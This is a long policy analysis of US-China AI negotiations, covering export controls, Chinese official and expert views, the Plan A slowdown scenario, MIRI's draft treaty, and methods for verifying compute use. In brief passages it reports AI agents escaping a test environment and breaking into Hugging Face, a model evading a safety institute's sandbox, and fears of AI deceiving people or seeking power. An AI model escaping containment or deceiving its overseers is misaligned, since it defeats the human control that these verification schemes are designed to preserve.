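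War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that inspections cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. An agreement requires a bargaining range, meaning a set of terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. A larger American lead would probably make China willing to accept worse terms, but it may also make the United States less willing to offer any. With China further behind, the United States would need less protection from it and would have a more valuable position to lose if an agreement went wrong. The bargaining range could therefore shift in America's favour without widening, or it could disappear.

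Trump's behaviour fits this worry. The Straits Times reported that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he told reporters at the time that a country in the lead does not open up. In May, Bessent said he doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead, presumably because China would then see less need for them. The same reasoning seems to apply to the United States when it is ahead.

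Trump has still agreed to a hotline and a military understanding while the US is ahead. A comfortable lead seems to make an American president more relaxed about guardrails that require the US to give up little, and less interested in those that require it to give up a lot. Trump is only one president, though, and another might be more afraid of the technology itself.

That fear is McGuire's best answer. In September he cited warnings from the leading American laboratories that humans could soon lose control of advanced models. A government that believed them would have a reason to slow down regardless of what China did. With a two-year lead, it could spend some months on testing without asking Beijing for anything. The lead would make an agreement with China easier to put off, but the government would eventually need one to stop a Chinese company from building the same dangerous system two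 years later.

Much also depends on what "modest" means. If McGuire is right that no country in the lead has ever signed away its overall advantage, the United States will accept only limits that leave its lead intact. Some useful rules might qualify, such as a shared ban on releasing models that can help make pathogens. A cap strict enough to stop the most dangerous systems from being built probably would not, unless it bound both countries so evenly that the United States stayed ahead.

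Another problem is who would enforce the American half of an agreement. In McGuire's account, China keeps its promise because it fears that the United States will detect a violation and retaliate. If China were far behind, it could not threaten the United States in the same way, so it would be accepting real limits in exchange for a promise it could neither check nor enforce. An American offer of inspections might help, but McGuire relies on American strength to pressure China and does not explain why Beijing would trust the resulting agreement.

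### What China might do instead

McGuire assumes that a China without hope of catching up would negotiate. It would have other choices.

China could steal American model weights, and it would gain more from doing so the further behind it was, because one successful theft could at most close the gap, whether that was eight months or two years. It could hide its best work, so that the United States no longer knew how large the gap was. It could threaten retaliation in another area, such as trade. Or it could sabotage American data centres. Sabotage would look more reasonable to Chinese leaders the more they saw American AI as a mortal danger, and McGuire's plan relies on their seeing it that way. He would answer that fear of reprisal would deter them. That may be true of an open attack, but it is less convincing for an untraceable cyber operation.

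Beijing could also spend more on its own industry. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an opinion article in Global Times, predicts this and adds that Washington would then treat China's efforts as a new threat and tighten restrictions again. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in discouraging export controls, but the weak orders for H200s fit the prediction. McGuire can reply that Chinese chipmakers are too far behind for the extra spending to work soon. In July he argued that China was becoming more reliant on American technology.

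Center and McGuire agree about Geneva, but Center's account of the last two years fits poorly with McGuire's argument. Center says that China now has several capable models, which have given it confidence, and that its leaders speak a little more openly about risk than they did in 2024. If a follower becomes more cooperative as it loses hope, China's leaders should have become less open as their confidence grew. But they can talk about risk without accepting limits, and Center also warned that Beijing might let Americans argue over safety while it keeps selling its models around the world.

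Pressure usually works best when the target can end it by giving way. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks, so Beijing could not win relief from the controls by agreeing to limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues instead that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should therefore use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to obtain a mutual slowdown. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would hold back some of the pressure in return for restraint. That would give China a reason to sign, but the United States would have to be willing to let up, which McGuire does not propose.

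Finally, McGuire's plan is slow. If Chinese progress stopped completely, China's lag would grow by one month every month, so it would take at least ten months to go from eight months to 18, and 16 months to reach 24. If China kept moving at half the American pace, it would take 20 to 32 months. McGuire writes that the hacking abilities of AI models double every four months, and at that rate they would be 32 times as great after 20 months. The two countries would have no agreed limits during that time. Amodei warned in September that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anyone who takes that warning seriously will find it hard to wait for maximum pressure to work.

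### The Brookings reply

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give the most direct published reply to McGuire in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, an article for the Brookings Institution. They argue that he is wrong to treat the dialogue as a route to mutual limits. Instead of negotiation, they propose regular meetings where technical experts from both governments compare how they test models and how they prevent cyberattacks, weapons misuse and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither country would make its own precautions depend on the other's.

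Their example is the 2024 US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons. They say that each government had its own reasons for keeping the decision to use these weapons in human hands, and that the two negotiated only when and how to say so publicly. A dialogue of this kind does not need an American lead of any size.

MacCarthy and Schonander are slightly unfair to McGuire. They present "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" as one of his goals for the dialogue, but he used the phrase to describe what a much weaker China might want later. For now, he too recommends a narrow dialogue on safety, and they quote him approvingly on keeping export controls out of it. They regard export controls and the talks as independent questions, so they accept that people who want tighter controls can support the talks. They object to using the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, and they would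 consider release restrictions only after confidence-building had restored some trust.

Their approach works for precautions that each country would take anyway, but a government that would pause only if its rival also paused needs a negotiation. McGuire does not seem to have answered them by name. In his September article, he accepts that a dialogue to share views on risk is warranted, but maintains that a real agreement on development will have to wait until China gives up hope of winning.

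Both articles imply that Washington can tighten export controls without ending the dialogue. The November rule on rented chips was a small test of this, since it came out just before the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi still discussed AI and, by Bessent's account, reached the military understanding. That suggests pressure and modest cooperation can coexist, but neither government was asking the other to slow down.

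## The Chinese case against limits that fix a lead in place

Chinese officials say that AI must stay under human control and that they want to work with Americans to keep it there. They object to rules that would hold China in second place, especially when the people proposing the rules also want to cut off China's access to chips. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, describes Beijing's aim as an equal role in setting standards.

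People in China hold this view in different forms. Officials want to separate safety from attempts to contain China. Many commentators think the American warnings are a sales pitch or a cover for a blockade. A smaller group of scientists and policy experts takes the warnings seriously, and at least one of them has signed a call for a pause.

### What officials want

Xi set out the official position on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to keep AI under human control and, in the next sentence, to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials often use for American export controls. He also called for better measures to prevent "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that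 this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI.

Arcesati was unsure how much to read into it. In Chinese policy, "control" can mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, as well as the ability to stop a machine. So Trump and Xi may agree on less than it seems when they both say that humans must stay in control.

Chinese regulators have been more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a safety framework of September 2024 included the possibility of future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, seeking power and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website mentioned threats to human survival. The third version came out on 14 September 2026,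 two days after Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the framework's drafters wrote that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" (AI helping to build better AI), which Amodei had also cited.

China is responding to these dangers with technical standards, security assessments and outside testing rather than a slower pace, while the government pushes AI into every industry. In May regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and officials are now drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. But Beijing can hold products back when it wants to. CNA notes that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules.

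The Foreign Ministry made both parts of the official case in September. On the 14th its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the American executives by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The next day he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and said the United Nations should have the main role in governing it, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The ministry accepts that the danger exists but does not want American companies to decide how to deal with it.

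### The charge of containment

Amodei's proposal was easy for Chinese critics to attack. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides asking the industry to slow down, he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He openly wanted to maintain the American lead because he thought a Chinese advantage could "pose grave danger" to the world.

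The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). An editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, dismissed support for Amodei from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play". The editorial, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, alleged that the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic about American AI.

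The claim about investors is weak, because an executive who says that his industry may lose control of its products and should slow down is unlikely to be trying to raise money. Chinese regulators also published a similar warning about self-improving AI on the day the editorial appeared. The claim that large companies want rules that would keep out competitors is more plausible, and some Americans suspect this too. In China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), the columnist Zhou Shuchun cites Vice-President JD Vance, who called the demands for regulation a "Trojan horse". Zhou himself thinks that fears of AI outrunning human control are "not entirely unfounded".

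The charge of containment is much stronger, and has grown stronger since September. Within days, Trump rejected the slowdown, the part of Amodei's plan that would have restrained American companies. In November, Washington adopted a part that restrains China when it issued the rule on rented chips. Amodei did not choose that combination, but Chinese officials have good reason to remember it when they hear the next American safety proposal.

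Global Times also argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. There is some evidence for this from July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. Chinese writers tend to exaggerate the episode. Zhou says that a Chinese company helped resolve the crisis, but according to CNA, Hugging Face described only forensic help. Still, the model was useful to a defender, and a strict ban on publishing weights might have made it unavailable.

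State media are less consistent about the chip controls themselves. China Daily's editorial says they have failed, citing the success of DeepSeek's models and of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But China would have little reason to object to the controls if they had failed entirely. They do seem to hurt China, since Huawei, its main supplier of AI computing equipment, said in September that it could not make enough to meet domestic demand, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*.

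### Why an equal pause could still be unequal

The Chinese objection also applies to plans much fairer than Amodei's. A pause that stopped both countries on the same day would preserve the American lead, and if the chip controls stayed in force, China could be worse off at the end of the pause than at the start.

In a hypothetical example, American companies have ten units of compute and add five a year, while Chinese companies have two and add half a unit a year. When the pause begins, the American advantage is five to one. Two years later it is 20 to 3, or nearly seven to one. The Americans can use all 20 units as soon as training resumes. To avoid this, the agreement would also have to stop the build-up of chips or relax the controls.

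A freeze can sometimes help the follower, though. It prevents Chinese companies from catching up if they otherwise would have, but it protects China if the American lead was about to grow, since being six months behind is better than being two years behind. State media tend to assume that China is catching up. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that, a freeze would look more attractive to them, and McGuire's reasoning on this point is sound.

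Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by an analyst who has joined Track II talks (unofficial talks between experts from the two countries), describes other obstacles on the Chinese side. Promises would be hard to verify thoroughly without access to a company's training data, code and weights. But some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations would become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and they would probably treat such access as a red line.

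Many Chinese observers also doubt that an American commitment would last. Congress or a later president could abandon it, and Washington might then use the same agreement to accuse China of not complying. The previous section discusses who would enforce the American half of an agreement.

Some Chinese observers also think that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is overwhelming. Bessent, by contrast, says the United States can hold talks because it is ahead. If the Chinese observers are right, Beijing's best route to a fair agreement is to catch up first, and a US campaign to widen the gap would only confirm their suspicions. There have been too few negotiations over AI to tell which account is more accurate.

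### The scientists and policy experts

Some prominent Chinese scientists are very worried about advanced AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements alongside those of officials. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published it. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The computer scientist Andrew Yao warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Both help lead China's AI safety institute.

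Senior officials quoted in the collection also sound worried. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China's ambassador to the UN said in 2023 that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

MIRI chose these statements because they help its cause, and none of them is an offer. The officials want rules, preferably under the UN, but they do not propose to stop Chinese companies from building stronger models. Zeng's signature is the only item in the collection that supports a pause. VTC News' *Huawei*, citing Reuters, reports that some Chinese researchers are among those who think a slowdown would help American companies keep their advantage.

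It is unclear how widely the scientists' fears are shared. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. But according to Geopolitechs' firsthand account of the unofficial talks, the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophes and loss of control, while Chinese policymakers and people in the industry were still mainly concerned with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Both accounts may be accurate, since Tse is describing experts and Geopolitechs is describing policymakers and industry, but policymakers and companies have more influence over what China would sign.

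Policy scholars tend to support cooperation on terms close to the official ones. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that Washington should not treat every question of AI governance as a matter of containment. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to cooperate on agents that escape control and on misuse by terrorists, and to agree on red lines. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. According to aisafetychina, Concordia AI's newsletter, she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

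In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) criticises Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions. She also criticises her own government for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which she says lets Americans set much of it. Her suggestions include contact points for emergencies, shared evaluation methods and common expectations about testing before release. None of these three scholars proposes a cap on development.

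### Huawei's remark and who should stop first

On 17 September reporters in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow down. He said that American companies might perceive a type of risk that Chinese ones "cannot", and that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel it too. He did not say that Chinese models are too weak to pose a systemic risk. In Huawei's own Chinese text of the session, released on 5 October and reported in IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), he added that once they had sped up, Chinese developers might feel the same way as the leading American ones. He also called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks.

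Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agrees with his premise. She told the Wall Street Journal that American AI is closer to the frontier, so people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

Xu did not propose an agreement, but his reasoning implies that if the worst dangers appear only at the frontier, the companies there, which are American, should stop first. Chinese companies would continue until they caught up, which has the same effect as the ceiling in the first section. Amodei's plan instead favors the United States, because the chip controls would restrain China whether or not American companies slowed down.

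Xu's argument has several problems. Developers may not notice a risk that already exists. Researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, so Chinese models already do some of the things that worry Americans. It would also be better to learn that a model is dangerous without having to build it. American laboratories could show Chinese experts what they have seen, although they would have to reveal something about their systems, and the Chinese would have to believe them. A Chinese company that published a model's weights before it noticed the danger could not take them back. Huawei would also gain from faster development, since it sells the equipment.

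He may still be right about how people come to take risks seriously. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and pay more attention now that those models are close to the frontier. She does not know whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. If catching up caused the change, McGuire's plan could backfire, because a China that was further behind might take the dangers less seriously. The 2024 framework is evidence against a link that simple, since its drafters were already writing about AI seeking power.

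### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Chan, the Brookings specialist, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He said they are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Many American arguments, by contrast, assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Chan attributes China's aims partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If the shortage is a major reason, those aims could change when it ends.

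Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that a race is under way. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China's public statements or actions obviously show it trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if Washington believes this story.

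The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, as Chan acknowledges. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing organised by Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu (Z.ai). The speakers included Zhipu's founder, the head of Moonshot AI and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. Talk of AGI attracts talent and investment, so it does not prove that these companies have a serious plan to build it, but it does show that the ambition exists in China as well as the US.

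The government's behaviour is harder to interpret. Chan compares its programme for a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but China needs chips to use AI widely as well as to train frontier models. The lack of secrecy may not last. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about whether a secret project exists.

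On balance, some Chinese companies want to reach AGI, while the state cares more about using AI but does not want to depend on an American lead. This is not a national race for superintelligence, but it could become one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### What China would want from a deal

If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals, a cap on the most powerful models would interfere fairly little with its plans. It would ask for enough chips to run the models it has, and the freedom to publish and sell them abroad. The United States could offer some of this in return for a limit. But the chips that run models can often train them too, so Washington would want to check how China used them.

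A freeze would be the worst option for a government that was racing for superintelligence and was behind, so it would hold out for a ceiling that stopped the leader first, or delay until it had caught up. If it signed a pause anyway, it would have a strong motive to break it.

A government that mostly fears American dominance would care less about building the strongest system than about making sure Washington was not alone in having one. It could accept a pause, even while in second place, if it could verify that American laboratories had stopped. This seems to me the most promising situation for an agreement, but neither chip sales nor maximum pressure would be enough to secure one.

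Beijing could probably make its companies comply in any of these cases, as the delays to their chatbots in 2023 suggest. So the companies' ambitions matter less to a deal than the government's.

China also wants other countries involved, and in July it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. In his speech there, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and AI weather warnings for 30 countries, but he announced no limit on AI models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She is waiting to see whether a broader range of countries will join.

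WAICO could make a limit on development harder to agree. Countries that join to get better access to AI are unlikely to welcome a rule that reserves the strongest models for those who already have them. Geopolitechs adds that a two-power agreement could undermine China's claim to speak for the developing world. Beijing might get round this by settling terms with Washington first and inviting others to join later, as Sun has suggested for the statement on nuclear weapons.

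### The American reply

Many Americans think Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from chip controls. Their main evidence is that China brought up export controls at Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs, some on the American side complained privately that the Chinese delegation did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

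Chinese statements since then give this reply some support. In his July speech Xi raised human control together with the misuse of national security, and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but she does not ask Washington to lift existing ones. In September Beijing agreed to an incident channel even though the published list of AI outcomes contained no concession on chips. Beijing also discourages companies from buying the H200s already on offer, which would be odd if it were using the talks mainly to get American chips, though it may be holding out for better chips or chipmaking tools.

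Washington can reasonably exclude chips from talks about a hotline, but not from talks about a pause, because the supply of chips would help decide which country led when training resumed. No Chinese negotiator could responsibly ignore that. Beijing could strengthen its case by naming the limits it would accept in return for looser controls, but it had not even published its aims for the dialogue when Xiao wrote in September.

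## The case for trading the lead for a verified slowdown

The Chinese objection to a freeze is that it would lock in an American advantage. Some Americans would answer that objection by giving up part of the advantage in return for a slowdown that both countries can verify. Like McGuire, they would bargain with the lead, but he would widen it first, while they expect the danger to arrive before that happens.

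In September the heads of some leading American AI companies moved part of the way towards this view, when Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call for a global slowdown. A company can't easily slow down alone, because its customers and researchers can leave for a faster rival. Musk has indicated that he is in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But Amodei's proposal offered China little in return for slowing down, and it came with tighter chip controls.

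The most detailed plan for making this trade is *AI 2040*, which most people call Plan A. It was published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit whose best-known member is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes a world where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

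### Plan A, step by step

Kokotajlo explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a long podcast interview from late July. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2029, after several frightening incidents, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI and China agrees. Each country declares where its AI chips are.
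2. Both stop training new models for about six months while engineers install monitoring equipment. Existing models go on serving customers.
3. Both governments move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can see what the chips are doing. Inspectors at the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the same places.
4. Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. Companies publish how they build their models, but not the weights.
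5. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at models about as capable as the best human experts. They set huge numbers of these models to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.
6. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, they go on to superintelligence. If it hasn't, the pause continues.

Even with the slowdown, the scenario has economic output doubling about once a year by the mid-2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans still in paid work. It puts the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

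Alexander gives three main reasons for not going much slower. Arms agreements tend not to last; Russia and the United States let New START expire in 2026. A hidden project could eventually catch up with the declared ones. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous model that now needs a data centre the size of a city might one day need only a university's computers. All three reasons favour a deal that achieves its purpose within a decade or two. A later section uses Gan's model to calculate how long such a pause could hold.

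### What each country would give up

Under Plan A, the United States would lose its lead in algorithms, the methods for training models, because Chinese companies could read them. It would keep its lead in compute, which the deal would help preserve. Kokotajlo calls giving up the algorithmic lead a serious concession to China, and preserving the compute lead a smaller concession to the United States. He has no strong view on the exact balance and would leave that to the negotiators.

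The plan depends on Kokotajlo's view that a six-month lead matters fairly little while AI improves at an ordinary pace. He thinks it would matter enormously in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research themselves and each generation quickly builds a better one. In the first section's example, a six-month lag was a gap of 12 points. If automated research made the leader improve ten times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of 120 points. A deal that prevents the explosion therefore removes most of the lead's potential value and much of China's reason to fear it.

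An American strategist could draw the opposite conclusion, that the lead is about to become extremely valuable and this is the worst time to trade it away. Kokotajlo has three answers. He thinks AI systems developed in a race would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. If they didn't, whoever commanded them, whether a president or a chief executive, might be able to end American democracy. And other countries might go to war to prevent that. The second answer may appeal to people who don't fear rogue AI, since the usual reason for wanting the United States to beat China is that the United States is a democracy.

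Even so, he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead can more easily believe that things are fine. McGuire's plan has the same weakness. Plan A avoids it by assuming an unusually wise American president, while the Chinese leaders in the scenario are meant to behave realistically.

### Why China might join

Kokotajlo gives two reasons Beijing might accept. Its leaders might come to believe they could lose control of AI, or they might conclude that the American advantage in chips will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. In the second case, as Alexander puts it, an enforced tie would be in their favour.

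Neither reason is strong yet. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He thinks they won't want a deal while they hold both views. He may be a little too pessimistic about the first, because Chinese regulators have written about AI seeking power since 2024. But including this risk in a framework is much easier than stopping the AI industry because of it.

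Jay Kimmel doubts that Beijing would negotiate while it is behind, and the Chinese observers who would rather catch up first lend his doubt some support. Plan A addresses this doubt better than McGuire's plan does, because the agreement would give China the American methods, so China would not have to give up its hope of catching up. But China would still have to accept a permanent disadvantage in chips, and it might prefer to wait if it expects to fix its chip shortage at home. Kokotajlo replies that Beijing may not have decades to wait, but this would persuade only someone who already expects superintelligence soon.

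Kokotajlo also thinks that American export controls have probably made a deal less likely, partly because they encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are hard to count. If Beijing wanted to prove that it had declared all its chips, it might be unable to, because it would not know where they all were. Washington would then suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

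### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to match it. He credits this change of mind to criticism from several people, including Richard Ngo, who had argued that domestic politics might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Many Americans already want stricter rules whatever China does, and Chinese officials might take an American proposal more seriously if American companies already had to follow it.

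He tentatively suggests limiting the share of their compute that AI companies can use for research and training. He estimates that the leading companies now use perhaps half for this. A rule could cap it at 20 per cent and require the other 80 per cent to go to serving customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Officials could enforce the rule without much technical expertise, and customers would probably get cheaper AI.

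Kokotajlo thinks China would gain only a little on the US if American AI slowed down, because so much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Chinese companies can see which American ideas work and copy them. They also distil American models, and he assumes that Chinese spies get much of the rest. He concludes that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI.

Scher and colleagues are less hopeful and estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. That is about the length of the lag, so they seem to assume that Chinese companies would keep progressing at their present speed even without American companies to follow. If Kokotajlo is right, catching up would take longer.

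A partial slowdown uses up less of the lead than a pause in either case. Suppose China is eight months behind and continues at full speed while American companies slow to half speed. China closes half a month of the gap every month and catches up after 16 months. If American companies slow by only a quarter, it takes 32 months. So the United States could try Kokotajlo's rule for half a year, see whether Beijing responded, and lose at most three months of its lead. It could accept that loss if its lead is eight months, but a lead of only three months, the lowest figure that US officials usually give, would be gone.

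### MIRI's stricter version

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, rather than slow it. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, and each would have a veto. Other countries would join later, under pressure if necessary.

The limits are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Anyone who owned computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s, the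 most anyone could keep undeclared, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the banned level.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project take nearly opposite positions on research. Under Plan A it would be published, whereas MIRI would ban the part that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. The cap would still be in force but would no longer protect anyone. Plan A also aims to hold back algorithmic progress, but by watching companies rather than silencing researchers. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one of its authors said he was open to stricter limits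 if governments came to want them, but worried that restricting what researchers could say would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

MIRI acknowledges that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is also a trade, but the United States would get only safety in return. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more may think that worthwhile, but it is hard to imagine anyone in the present administration agreeing.

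The burden of inspection would also be uneven. An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, includes a scenario in which monitoring falls mostly on the United States because it holds most of the chips. American companies would then host far more foreign inspectors than Chinese companies would, while US officials worried mainly about chips that China had not declared. An American president would find that hard to explain to Congress, even if the rules were the same for both countries.

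### Which checks exist today

The proposals combine several kinds of check, and some are much closer to being ready than others.

| Check | What it would show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records from chipmakers and chip factories | How many chips each country has | Possible now, except for smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large undeclared data centres | Intelligence agencies can do this now |
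| Visits to declared sites | That the chips are present, or switched off | Possible now with both countries' consent |
| Devices that monitor the traffic between chips | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | In design; needs pilots and mass production |
| Audits that rerun samples of the work | Whether a company described its training honestly | In design |
| Locks inside the chips | Nothing by themselves, but they could stop forbidden uses | Secure versions still need development |

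A crude pause would need no new technology. Kokotajlo says that each government could send people to the other's data centres tomorrow to touch the chips and confirm that they were cold. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and use among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

A slowdown is harder to verify if the chips stay on, because a chip that answers customers' questions can also help to train a model. Inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart without reading customers' messages or taking the company's secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do this. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between chips, and the operator commits to those records beforehand so that it can't alter them later.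 Inspectors then choose samples at random and check them in a sealed facility with no outside connection, partly by rerunning the computations. A mismatch would suggest that the chips had been doing something else. Inspectors need to check only a small share of the work because the operator doesn't know which samples they will choose.

Nobody has shown that this works at full scale. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved problems with splitting the light signal in fibre-optic cables, and doubts about whether manufacturers could make enough devices able to handle the traffic. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would take six to 18 months and cost less than $10 billion for the first equipment, after which monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. That is a small sum for this industry, and governments could pay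 for the work now without an agreement.

McGuire's claim that the United States could not verify an agreement is therefore too strong when applied to a complete shutdown of declared sites. It is reasonable, for now, when applied to a slowdown that leaves the chips running, which both governments would find easier to accept.

### Who restarts ahead

Before signing, both governments would consider what would happen when the pause ended. If Plan A went well, the two countries would restart with the same published methods, but the United States would have more chips. It would probably still be ahead, though by less than before.

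A collapse would be more dangerous. Chip factories would have kept working during the slowdown, so the companies would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, which would leave almost no time to notice a mistake.

Plan A tries to prevent this by making new data centres easy to destroy. The chips could need a regular code from the rival country to keep running. Or each country could build its new data centres near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could seize them without bombing anyone's home territory. If the deal broke down, each government would destroy the other's new chips, leaving both with roughly what they had in 2029.

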